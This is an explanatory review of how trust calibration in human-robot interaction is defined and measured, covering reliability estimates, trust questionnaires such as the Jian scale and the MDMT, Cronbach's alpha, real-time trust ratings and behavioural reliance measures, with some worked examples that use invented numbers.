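# Measuring trust calibration in human-robot interaction

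## What does it mean for trust in a robot to be calibrated?

Trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Suppose a person and a robot arm are clearing a table together, and the arm reaches for a wine glass. The person can let it carry on, or stop it and move the glass by hand. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) put people in this position in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Newcomers stopped the arm because they feared it would break the glass, although it could handle every object on the table. Their trust fell short of the arm's ability. If the arm had been clumsy and the newcomers had let it carry on, their trust would have exceeded its ability. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces interest in such mismatches to human factors research of the 1980s on people who operated automated systems.

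Chen and colleagues also assign points to each outcome. The pair gains 3 points if the arm clears a glass safely, loses 9 if it breaks the glass, and gets nothing if the person steps in. If the arm succeeds with probability *p*, leaving it alone yields 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero whenever *p* exceeds 0.75. A person who knows only the arm's success rate should therefore leave it alone if it clears nine glasses in ten safely and step in if it clears six in ten.

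### Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that draws mainly on autopilots, process plants and other automation. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's ..." when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning that the person has something to lose. In the table-clearing task, the person loses nothing if the arm drops a plastic bottle. Even someone who distrusts the arm has no reason to stop it there, so we learn little about trust when they let it take the bottle.

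Reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act or decide, or of following its advice. Reliability is the share of the robot's attempts at a stated task, under stated conditions, that succeed. Some roboticists use "reliability" more to mean consistency. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) requires that a robot's successes and failures both repeat under similar conditions.

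Trustworthiness is also a property of the robot, and a broader one. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance in a given context. Lee and See use the word more narrowly, for automation that performs efficiently and reliably. The arm at the table was trustworthy in this sense, but newcomers still misjudged it. Lee and See call automation "trustable" if it helps people judge its abilities correctly. Being trustworthy in their sense can conflict with being trustable, because a complex algorithm may perform better but be harder to understand. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system will sometimes be the better choice.

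Some sociologists would not call this trust. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, report that researchers on human-robot interaction have no agreed definition of trust, and they set out the case against borrowing the word from human relationships. Trust between people involves mutual commitment, the possibility of betrayal, deference to the other's judgement and a right to make demands. A robot offers none of these, so on this view people only rely on robots, as they would on a sound tool. Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation, a goal and something at stake, and the person beside the table has all three. Researchers can also compare an expectation about performance with a robot's record, whether or not they call that expectation trust.

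### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See place trust in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. At the table, the person may believe that the gripper closes gently and that the arm hasn't dropped anything. Those beliefs shape an attitude, which is how confident the person is that the glass will arrive unbroken. That attitude inclines the person to let the arm continue, so they keep their hand where it is.

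The beliefs can concern what the automation does, how it works, or why its designers built it, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Only beliefs about performance can be compared directly with a success rate. A person who trusts the arm because it comes from a respected manufacturer may be right to trust it, even without having seen it grasp anything.

In this model, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and confidence in one's own skill also shape the intention to rely on it. People sometimes deliberately let a system perform badly to learn how it behaves. They may also lack the time to act on an intention they have formed. Most of the evidence that Lee and See cite comes from automation other than robots. In a study of a car navigation aid, for example, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance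 more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a person with steady hands and an expensive glass might stop the arm even if they trust it fairly highly.

How people use a robot also affects what they believe about it. A person who always stops the arm never sees that it can carry a glass. Lee and See describe this as a loop in which people do not use automation they distrust, and so learn little about it. They suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover after faulty automation improves.

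### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms of three properties. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; when resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function (functional specificity) or a particular moment and situation (temporal specificity).

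A person can do well on calibration and badly on resolution. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, Ana and Ben estimate how often a robot arm succeeds with each of four objects.

| Object | Arm's actual success rate | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 98% | 83% | 96% |
| Fish can | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| Mug | 84% | 80% | 85% |
| Wine glass | 48% | 79% | 51% |
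| Average | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Ana's and Ben's estimates are both exactly right on average. But the arm's success rate falls by 50 points from bottle to glass, while Ana's estimate falls by only 4. Ana underestimates the arm by 15 points on the bottle and overestimates it by 31 on the glass. These errors cancel in the average but still affect Ana's decision about the glass. Ana's estimate of 79% is above the 75% at which leaving the glass to the arm seems worthwhile, so Ana lets it proceed. Under the payoffs that Chen and colleagues set, Ana loses an average of 3.24 points per glass, while Ben steps in and loses nothing.

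Ana's estimates may be flat because her trust has low functional specificity, meaning that she applies a single impression of the robot to everything it does. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user who sees a robot grasp reliably and assumes that it will also hand objects over safely. Ana's trust would show low temporal specificity if the arm's camera were failing in the evening light and she still trusted the arm as much as she did at noon.

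People can be more discriminating than Ana. Lee and See report that in simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. They also report that some people's trust closely followed changes in the automation's capability, while other people's hardly changed. Averaging over a group can hide these differences, just as averaging over tasks hides Ana's errors.

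### Overtrust, undertrust, misuse and disuse

Overtrust is trust above what the robot's capability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See say "distrust") is trust below it. Both are attitudes. Lee and See describe the behaviour that may follow with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse means relying on automation in ways that violate assumptions its safe use depends on, and disuse means rejecting capabilities the automation has. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

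In human-robot teams, undertrust reduces efficiency and overtrust compromises safety, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). Raising trust is therefore a poor goal in itself, and Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

A person's behaviour may also not match their trust. Someone may overtrust the arm but still stop it because the glass belonged to their grandmother, which is overtrust without misuse. A decision can also be reasonable even if it turns out badly. An arm that succeeds with 95% of glasses will break about one in twenty. The usual scoring of single decisions counts leaving that glass to the arm as over-reliance, because the arm failed, even though that choice had the better expected result.

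### What has to match what

Researchers use "calibrated" to describe three different things: a person's feeling of trust, their estimate of the robot's reliability, and their pattern of behaviour. Pagliarani and colleagues separate accurate beliefs about a robot's abilities and limits from an appropriate level of comfort with it. For example, someone can be certain that a robot arm will succeed and still tense up as it swings past. Pagliarani and colleagues also note that a robot's appearance and motion affect both beliefs and comfort.

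Each of the three relates to capability differently. An estimate is the simplest to compare because it has the same unit as the robot's record. If Ana says 79% and the arm achieves 48%, her error is 31 points. A feeling has no such unit, so if a person rates their trust at 5 out of 7 and the arm succeeds 90% of the time, we can't tell from those numbers whether 5 is too high or too low.

How often a person should leave a robot alone depends on the stakes as well as the robot's success rate, so the two percentages can be very different. Suppose a robot arm handles glasses with 90% reliability, and each success earns 3 points, each breakage loses 9, and stepping in earns nothing. Leaving the arm alone every time earns an average of 1.8 points per glass, while stepping in at random one time in ten earns 1.62. Unless the person can tell which attempts are likely to fail, they do best by always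 stepping in when reliability is below 75% and never stepping in when it is above that.

Studies often blur these distinctions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) observes that although trust calibration and appropriate reliance are separate concepts, researchers studying AI decision aids measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the system's advice.

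Whichever of the three a study examines, calibration is a relation between the person's trust and the robot's trustworthiness, so it cannot be measured from the person alone. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for AI systems, defines this relation as a signed gap, Δ = H − M, where H is an estimate of the human's trust and M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. A gap above some tolerance τ counts as overtrust, a gap below −τ as undertrust, and anything between as calibrated. The designer chooses τ, which should be smaller for riskier tasks. The formula assumes that H and M share a scale, but a feeling of trust does not provide one.

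A trust score of 6 out of 7 may be overtrust in one robot and undertrust in another. If a friendlier voice raises the score from 5 to 6, trust has increased, but calibration may have improved or worsened, depending on the robot's ability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) finds that much empirical work on AI systems still measures trust with a single overall self-report.

### The robot's side of the comparison

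What the robot can do needs to be measured as carefully as trust, because a robot's reliability usually varies with the setting and the task. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a learned program that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements, in simulated rooms. It completed 85% of its attempts in a tidy study and 48% in a cluttered office. The task matters at least as much. In simulation, the model in *MolmoB0T* (2026) succeeded at 93.5% of attempts to pick up objects of a few familiar kinds, and at 26.4% of attempts to set one object down next to another. A person who trusts either system to succeed about 80% of the time may be right or badly wrong, depending on the setting and the task.

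Newer systems may vary less between settings. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), π0.5's success fell by 18.7 to 31.8 points, depending on the type of task, when the test scenes were randomised, while the success of three newer foundation models changed by at most 8 points. A user could not safely have assumed this steadiness without testing.

Small tests leave wide uncertainty about a robot's reliability. Evaluations typically use fewer than 15 trials per task, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Even 12 successes in 15 trials, or 80%, are compatible at the 95% confidence level with a true rate from about 52% to 96%. Because that range extends well to both sides of the 75% threshold for leaving the wine glass to the arm, so few trials could not establish whether the person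 who stopped the arm had undertrusted it. Reliability also varies with the test conditions. In the paper's own 2,331 trials with a real arm on three tasks, performance depended most on the object's position, somewhat less on the camera's viewpoint and least on the table's height, although the paper cautions that this ranking depends on how far each is varied.

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In the cluttered office, π0.5's 48% falls to 40% if attempts that knock other objects or press hard on the furniture don't count as successes. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust in AI advice requires a known and stable standard of correctness. A hiker can check whether an AI system picked the shorter of two paths, but nobody can say in advance which path will avoid an injury. Success is fairly easy to define for the arm, because a wine glass either arrives whole or breaks.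 It is harder to define for a care robot that must decide when to wake a resting patient, since the patient, the nurse and the family may disagree about what a good decision is. Until they agree on a standard, there is no reliability figure for anyone's trust to match.

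## What do trust questionnaires for robots measure?

A person's trust in a robot is usually measured with a questionnaire. People who have worked with a robot, or only watched it, rate words or statements about it, and the researcher turns the ratings into a score. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews measures of trust in automation generally and warns that newcomers often write their own questions without validating them. The review covers 30 separate scales, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), as well as many single questions. Five questionnaires recur in research on robots. Some mostly cover performance, while others also cover honesty, friendliness or comfort, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different beliefs.

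### Five instruments

The oldest of the five comes from process control, where Muir and Moray (1996) had operators of a simulated plant rate its automation. They treated trust as the sum of six components, which *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) lists as predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability. The first three came from psychologists' work on trust between romantic partners. Operators rate from low to high, for instance, how well they can predict the machine's behaviour from moment to moment, or how much faith they have that it will cope with conditions it has not yet met. A high total means that an operator judges a machine they have been running favourably overall, but the faith item also covers situations for which they have no direct evidence.

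Jian and colleagues objected that researchers had picked such components from theory, so they built a scale from how people understand the word "trust". They asked 120 people how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Some participants had automated systems in mind, some had other people, and some had neither. Words that rated high for trust nearly always rated low for distrust (the correlation was −0.95 for automated systems), so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposites. Thirty people, ten of them with automated systems in mind, then compared 30 of the words pair by pair. Jian and colleagues used cluster analysis to group the words that people found similar, and turned the groups into 12 statements. For example, "deception", "lie", "falsity", "betray", "misleading", "phony" and "cheat" became "The system is deceptive".

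Jian, Bisantz and Drury's trust scale, published in 2000, is the most widely used self-report measure of trust in automation. People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are unfavourable, and seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system". The researcher reverses the ratings of the unfavourable statements and averages all 12. The average measures how favourably the person views the system overall, including its integrity as well as its performance. It also includes how familiar the person feels with the system, which can increase through use alone, even if the system performs badly.

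Nobody in the word studies had to operate a machine. According to expert reviewers in *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's online catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements. The reviewers also say it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements as questionnaire items.

Schaefer (2016) designed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI specifically for robots, using expert judgement and a series of experiments to reduce more than 150 candidate items to 40. Each item completes the question "What % of the time will this robot be…", and HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists endings such as "dependable", "reliable", "friendly", "incompetent" and "considered part of the team". Researchers reverse-score the unfavourable items and average the answers into a score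 from 0 to 100%. Experts also recommended a 14-item short form for some tasks, although the database's reviewers could identify only 11 of the 14 items in Schaefer's paper.

The percentage averages answers about different qualities, so it is not a success rate. Suppose a person expects a robot arm to be reliable and dependable 90% of the time, and friendly and pleasant 30% of the time. Those four answers average 60%, but the person does not expect the arm to fail 40% of the time.

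Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2016) wrote a ten-item scale for people who work beside industrial robots. According to the HRI Scale Database's *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), they identified the robot's performance and physical attributes as the main factors in these workers' trust. Heron and Lau (2026) gave the items on a five-point scale in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, and quote one as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A high average partly reflects comfort with the robot, so two workers who are equally confident that it will succeed can score differently.

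The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) measures different kinds of trust separately. In the version described in *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), people rate how well 16 words or phrases fit an agent, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). The Reliable, Capable, Ethical and Sincere subscales have four items each. Researchers average the first two subscales into "capacity trust" and the last two into "moral trust". People can also tick "Does Not Fit", which researchers treat as a missing answer. The current version, from 2020, has 20 items in five subscales: Reliable, Competent, Ethical, Transparent and Benevolent. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill" among the Benevolent items.

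Malle and Ullman (2023) explain how they arrived at these groups in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. Participants rated 62 words on a line between trust in ability and trust in character, and the ratings fell into four groups rather than the two the researchers had expected. For the newer version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into between two and six unlabelled bins. Most used four or more, although fewer would have been less work, and the names they gave their bins matched the five subscales.

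| Instrument | Items | How people answer | What can raise the score besides performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray's items | 6 components | Low to high | Faith, perceived responsibility |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale | 12 | 1 to 7 | Perceived integrity, familiarity |
| Schaefer's scale | 40 or 14 | 0 to 100% of the time | Friendliness, feeling like a teammate |
| Industrial collaboration scale | 10 | 1 to 5 | Comfort with the robot's movement |
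| MDMT | 16 or 20 | 0 to 7, or "Does Not Fit" | Perceived honesty and kindness, in separate subscales |

### What a high alpha means

Papers that use these scales nearly always report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. Items are internally consistent if people who give a robot higher ratings than others do on one trait, such as dependability, also tend to give it higher ratings on the other traits, such as reliability and competence. Alpha is roughly the average correlation between people's scores on two halves of the items, taken over every possible split. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) recommends an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one.

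Alpha depends on the number of items as well as on how closely they are related. If the items vary equally, then

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between two of them. With a modest average correlation of 0.3, four items give an alpha of 0.63, 14 items give 0.86 and 40 items give 0.94. A long questionnaire can thus reach an impressive alpha even if its items are only loosely related.

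A very high alpha can also mean that the items repeat one another. Razin and Feigh suggest an upper limit of 0.95, or even 0.9. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* introduces a three-item version of the Jian scale, in which people rate their confidence in a system, its reliability and how far they can trust it. Its alpha was 0.97. By the formula above, the average correlation between the items was more than 0.9, so people answered all three questions in nearly the same way, and the second and third added little to the first.

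A high alpha shows that the answers to a scale's questions agree closely with one another, but not that the scale measures trust. If a researcher gave the title "Trust" to twelve questions about how much people like the look of a robot arm, the answers would still agree closely. Showing that the questions measure trust requires other evidence of validity.

### One kind of trust or several

Using alpha also means assuming that the items measure a single thing. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. In the Jian scale they tend to find two groups, the unfavourable statements and the favourable ones. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* confirmed this split among people who read short descriptions of AI systems.

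The split between the two groups of items may mean that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, contrary to what Jian and colleagues concluded from the words they studied. A person may be sure that a robot arm isn't deceptive but have little confidence in its grip, and a single average hides that combination. Or the split may come from the wording. Some people read carelessly and miss that a high number on "The system is deceptive" is a bad rating, which would weaken the correlation between the two groups. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* could not rule this out. It still recommends the scale because the 12 items are internally consistent (they have a high alpha), but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

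The MDMT has the opposite difficulty. People sort trust words into about five groups, but when they rate an actual agent, the five subscales often correlate above 0.5 and factor analysis typically finds only two factors. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may have a finer understanding of trust in general than they apply to any one robot. They also argue that subscales can be distinct even if they usually move together, as height and weight do. A better test is whether each subscale responds to its own kind of information. In Ullman's doctoral research, it did. Learning that an agent was kind changed ratings of benevolence more than ratings on the other subscales.

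Evidence from live robots is weaker. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot, controlled by a hidden operator, deliberately violated people's trust. Moral trust on the MDMT fell clearly below its starting level (*p* = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 participants. With so few people, a *p*-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that performance trust did not change, so the experiment does not establish that the violations affected the two kinds of trust differently.

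### Evidence of validity

A valid trust score should change when a system becomes more or less trustworthy, correlate with related attitudes, and predict what people intend to do. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the Jian scale on all three counts. In its first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher among those who read about good performance. Scores also tended to be higher among people inclined to trust machines, though mostly not among people inclined to trust other people. The scores predicted whether participants said they would use the system better than age, education or general attitudes did.

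This is good evidence that the scale detects large differences in how systems appear in written descriptions. It is weaker evidence about robots, because participants did not interact with a system and risked nothing by trusting one. They also rated their trust and their intentions in the same sitting on similar seven-point scales, and a person who tends to choose high numbers will do so on both. Their answers do not show how closely trust scores match behaviour.

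The three-item version has no questions about fairness or honesty, yet its scores dropped when people read about a system with less integrity. This may be reasonable, because it is unwise to rely on a system that serves someone else's interests. But it complicates measuring calibration, because a low score on confidence and reliability does not necessarily mean that people expect the system to fail often.

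Schaefer's scale and the MDMT were written for robots, but their validation has a similar gap. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that people in the MDMT's validation studies read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, gave a rating, and then gave another after receiving new information. A questionnaire that works for such sentences may not work reliably in a real or simulated encounter with a robot, and the paper raises the same doubt about Schaefer's scale. Malle and Ullman acknowledge part of the problem. They note that validating a new measure requires events known to change trust by a predictable amount, and that human-robot interaction has hardly any.

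### Questions that do not fit the robot

Some items make little sense for some robots. In a 2021 experiment, people considered a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation. Many answered that items such as "This robot is principled" did not apply to this robot, or to robots in general. In a second experiment, with a humanoid robot that played games, the frequency of these answers changed, even for items that people had said applied to no robot. Overall trust scores stayed about the same whether or not these answers were counted, but counting them changes how the scores are interpreted.

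A questionnaire without an opt-out forces people to rate a robot even on items that don't seem to apply to it. Suppose someone rates a robot arm at 6 out of 7 on eight items about ability, and at 0 on eight moral items because the words seem meaningless for an arm. Their average is 3, which looks like distrust. With a "Does Not Fit" option, they would skip the moral items and their average would be 6. Malle and Ullman report that simpler robots attract more "Does Not Fit" answers, especially on the moral subscales. A comparison of a simple arm with a talking humanoid may therefore use different items for each robot, even if all participants received the same form.

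### Long scales and single questions

If the items on a scale mostly measure the same thing, a single question might work as well. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared a 'trust in automation' scale, the MDMT and one direct question in a scenario where a robot made errors during COVID-19 triage. All three were equally sensitive to the change in trust, so the single question is useful for studies in public places, where few passers-by will fill in 20 items.

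The finding applies to distinct breaks in trust. Measures that both detect a large change in trust are not necessarily equally good at measuring a small one. A single question also cannot show whether people lost faith in the robot's competence or in its honesty.

A single question can, however, be more specific than a scale. Malle and Ullman observe that "Do you trust X?" is often too vague, but "Do you trust X to do Y?" may be enough if the researcher can specify Y. For example, a researcher could ask someone beside the table-clearing arm how much they trust it to carry this wine glass. None of the five instruments above measures trust separately for the glass and the plastic bottle unless the researcher rewrites the items or gives them once for each object. Otherwise, a person whose trust depends heavily on the object has to average over objects in their head, and the researcher cannot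 see how they did it.

### Biased and altered scales

A questionnaire's form can influence the answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found evidence that the Jian scale inflates trust scores. A constant upward bias does little harm in an experiment that compares two robots, because it raises both scores. It matters much more if a researcher takes a score above the midpoint as a sign that people trust a robot, or trust it too much. The standard form puts all five unfavourable statements before the seven favourable ones. Shuffling the items at least prevents everyone from seeing them in the same order.

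Researchers also change the scales, often for good practical reasons. They drop items, replace "the system" with "the robot", or alter the number of response points. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines changes to the Jian scale, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure. The evidence of validity applies to the original scale, so a changed version needs to be validated separately.

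Trust items are also sometimes used to describe a person's general outlook. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) adapted items from established trust measures, citing Jian and colleagues, to describe their participants' "robot trust". They then used it, along with personality and empathy, to predict which actions each person would like a robot to take. Since no particular robot is involved, there is no particular capability to compare such a score with.

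Results are hard to compare across studies because so many scales and versions are in use. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) sorted 263 items from 63 recent studies of AI and robots by whether they concern performance, benevolence, integrity or overall trust. Razin and Feigh attempted a fuller mapping by collecting the most cited and best validated questionnaires, working out which factors were the same under different names, and combining the statistical models from studies that used those questionnaires. They conclude that the field is converging on a common structure for trust in automation.

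Such a map helps readers see that "competence" in one study corresponds to "ability" in another. However, the scales are less independent than their agreement suggests. Jian and colleagues took many of their candidate words from earlier questionnaires, and Malle and Ullman drew theirs from the scientific literature and a thesaurus. Scales that draw on the same sources would agree to some extent even if they all left out something important. Razin and Feigh also set out to describe trust as people consciously conceive of it, so agreement among the questionnaires does not show that the trust they measure is accurate.

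### A shortened scale in a 2026 study

Heron and Lau's pilot study shows how much these choices matter. Participants solved two puzzles with Misty II, a small mobile robot that held spoken conversations without a hidden human operator. The robot offered some participants encouragement and help when it inferred that they were struggling, while it mainly answered questions for the others. Afterwards everyone completed 9 of the 10 items from the industrial scale and 12 items from Schaefer's scale, which Heron and Lau had reworded to suit a conversation. Alpha was high for both, at 0.95 for the industrial scale and 0.89 for Schaefer's.

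On a scale from 0 to 100, the responsive robot scored 67 on the industrial items and the neutral one scored 39. On Schaefer's items, the scores were 77 and 59. But the two groups had similar accuracy on the puzzles, 66% and 60%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

People trusted the warm, responsive robot more than the neutral one. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, because the transcripts suggest that the responsive robot was also more helpful. Heron and Lau found helpful guidance in 84% of its exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral robot, and unhelpful contributions in 2%, compared with 8%. Puzzle accuracy can't show whether the responsive robot was more able, because accuracy also depends on the person's skill and the robot didn't know the answer to the second puzzle.

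The trust difference is also uncertain. Heron and Lau excluded five sessions in which speech recognition had broken down, so the figures above come from 24 people. When they included those sessions, their estimates of the effect fell by about half, to roughly 7 points on either scale, and were compatible with no effect. Real users would also meet a robot that sometimes fails to understand them, so the lower estimates are the relevant ones for some purposes.

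### Before, during or after the interaction

Before people have used a robot, their answers reflect its appearance, its reputation and their own general readiness to trust machines. Kohn and colleagues recommend measuring that readiness at this stage, because its influence fades as people gain experience. They recommend measuring trust itself during or after the interaction.

An early score is still useful as a baseline. Heron and Lau measured general attitudes to robots in advance but asked about trust in Misty only afterwards. Their results therefore cannot show whether the responsive robot gained people's trust or the neutral robot lost it.

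People who rate their trust only once, at the end, have to summarise the whole encounter from memory. Repeated ratings can show how trust developed. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 15 drivers made ten trips over two months along a set route with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Their scores on the Jian scale climbed steeply after the first trip and levelled off after the fifth. Drivers also tended to forget limitations that they had read about in the manual but never met on the road. Steady scores can therefore mean that people have learned what a system does on the usual route, but they do not guarantee that trust would be well calibrated elsewhere.

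Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured how trust changed after individual events. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched bricks in one task and counted them in another. They completed the 14-item version of Schaefer's scale at several points in each task. Trust rose after the robot succeeded and dropped sharply after it failed. When the robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust recovered by 44% in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

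Ratings of interaction and communication accounted for most of the recovery in trust after the robot apologized, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. Someone who saw only the total score might think that people had regained confidence in the robot's ability to fetch bricks, which an apology does not improve. The total alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the apology made trust more accurate.

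Frequent questionnaires also have drawbacks. Answering twelve items interrupts the task and may change how people see the robot, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version. Malle and Ullman worry that people who see the same 20 words repeatedly will stop thinking about them, and have found that ten items work well for repeated use.

### Real-time ratings and the area under the trust curve

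Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, reduced the questionnaire to one button press every 25 seconds, which recorded whether a participant's trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Participants guided a real robot along a course and could let it drive itself, but its self-driving mode became unreliable at planned moments.

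Researchers can add these answers up into a curve. Trust starts at zero, and each answer *c* moves it up by 1, down by 1 or not at all, so the level after prompt *i* is *T*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ₋₁ + *c*ᵢ. Researchers take the area under this curve to summarise a session in one number. If each level lasts until the next prompt, the area is the sum of the levels multiplied by 25 seconds, the time between prompts.

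Desai and colleagues' running record showed that people lost trust when the robot failed early in a run, but a questionnaire at the end did not detect the loss. Trust also showed inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's reliability. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of Changing Reliability on Trust of Robot Systems* (2012), Desai and other colleagues found that participants' trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. People's ratings of a robot may therefore partly reflect how well they think they handled it.

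However, the area does not reflect the order of events. In the invented example below, Carla's robot starts well and then keeps failing, while Dev's robot gradually earns Dev's trust.

| Prompt | Carla's answer | Carla's trust level | Dev's answer | Dev's trust level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
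| 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 3 |
| Sum of levels | | 9 | | 9 |

Both areas are 9 × 25 = 225, even though Carla ends where she began and Dev ends three steps higher. If both robots had now become unreliable, Carla would have noticed and Dev would not, but their areas would still be the same. The area also grows with the length of a session, so researchers who compare sessions of different lengths need to divide it by time. Here that gives an average level of 1.5 for both.

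The button presses also have limits. A slight doubt and a complete loss of trust both count as −1. Everyone's curve also starts at zero, whether they arrived enthusiastic or sceptical, so two people at the same level on the curve may not trust the robot equally. Researchers can at least tell the enthusiasts from the sceptics by asking one question before the session about how much each person trusts the robot.

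## What do reliance, compliance and intervention rates measure?

Instead of relying on self-reports such as questionnaires and button presses, researchers can record whether people hand the robot a task, follow its advice, monitor it or take over. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, points out that participants may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, and may claim more trust than they would show if they had something to lose. Records of behaviour avoid both problems, but the researcher has to decide which behaviour counts as trust, and the same act can have several causes. For this reason, Kohn and colleagues hold that behaviour is, strictly speaking, a measure of risk-taking rather than trust. Trust influences risk-taking, but so do the risk a person perceives and the circumstances.

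### What to count and what to divide by

Most behavioural measures are fractions, and changing the denominator can change the result as much as changing what people do.

| Measure | What the researcher counts | What the researcher divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Tasks the person hands to the robot | Tasks the person could have handed over or kept |
| Following advice | Choices the person changes to match the robot's advice | Choices that at first differed from the advice |
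| Compliance with alerts | Alerts the person acts on | Alerts the robot gives |
| Reliance on silence | Periods without an alert in which the person takes no action | All periods without an alert |
| Intervention rate | Robot actions the person stops, overrides or takes over | Robot actions the person was free to stop |
| Time engaged | Minutes the robot or automation is in control | Minutes it was available |
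| Takeover time | Seconds from an alert or fault until the person takes control | Number of takeovers |
| Monitoring by gaze | Time the person spends looking at the robot or its work | Time in which the person could have looked there |

Delegation is an active choice because the person gives up control instead of failing to take it back. Some robot studies measure it with a single decision at the end. Rezaei Khavas describes experiments in which participants choose which of several robots, or whether a robot or a human, should do a second task. Because each person makes only one choice, the result describes the group and not any individual.

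The first, third and sixth measures in the table can differ widely for the same session. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, used all three with 17 military aviators in a flight-task simulator, so the evidence is from automation other than robots. They counted delegation when an aviator switched the automation on unprompted, compliance when the aviator did so after a prompt, and reliance as the share of task time with the automation on. An aviator who switched it on unprompted at the start and left it on would have one delegation, no compliance and 100% reliance. The aviators also delegated more in some subtasks than in others, notably tracking a target and managing resources, so a change in the mix of tasks could change the delegation rate.

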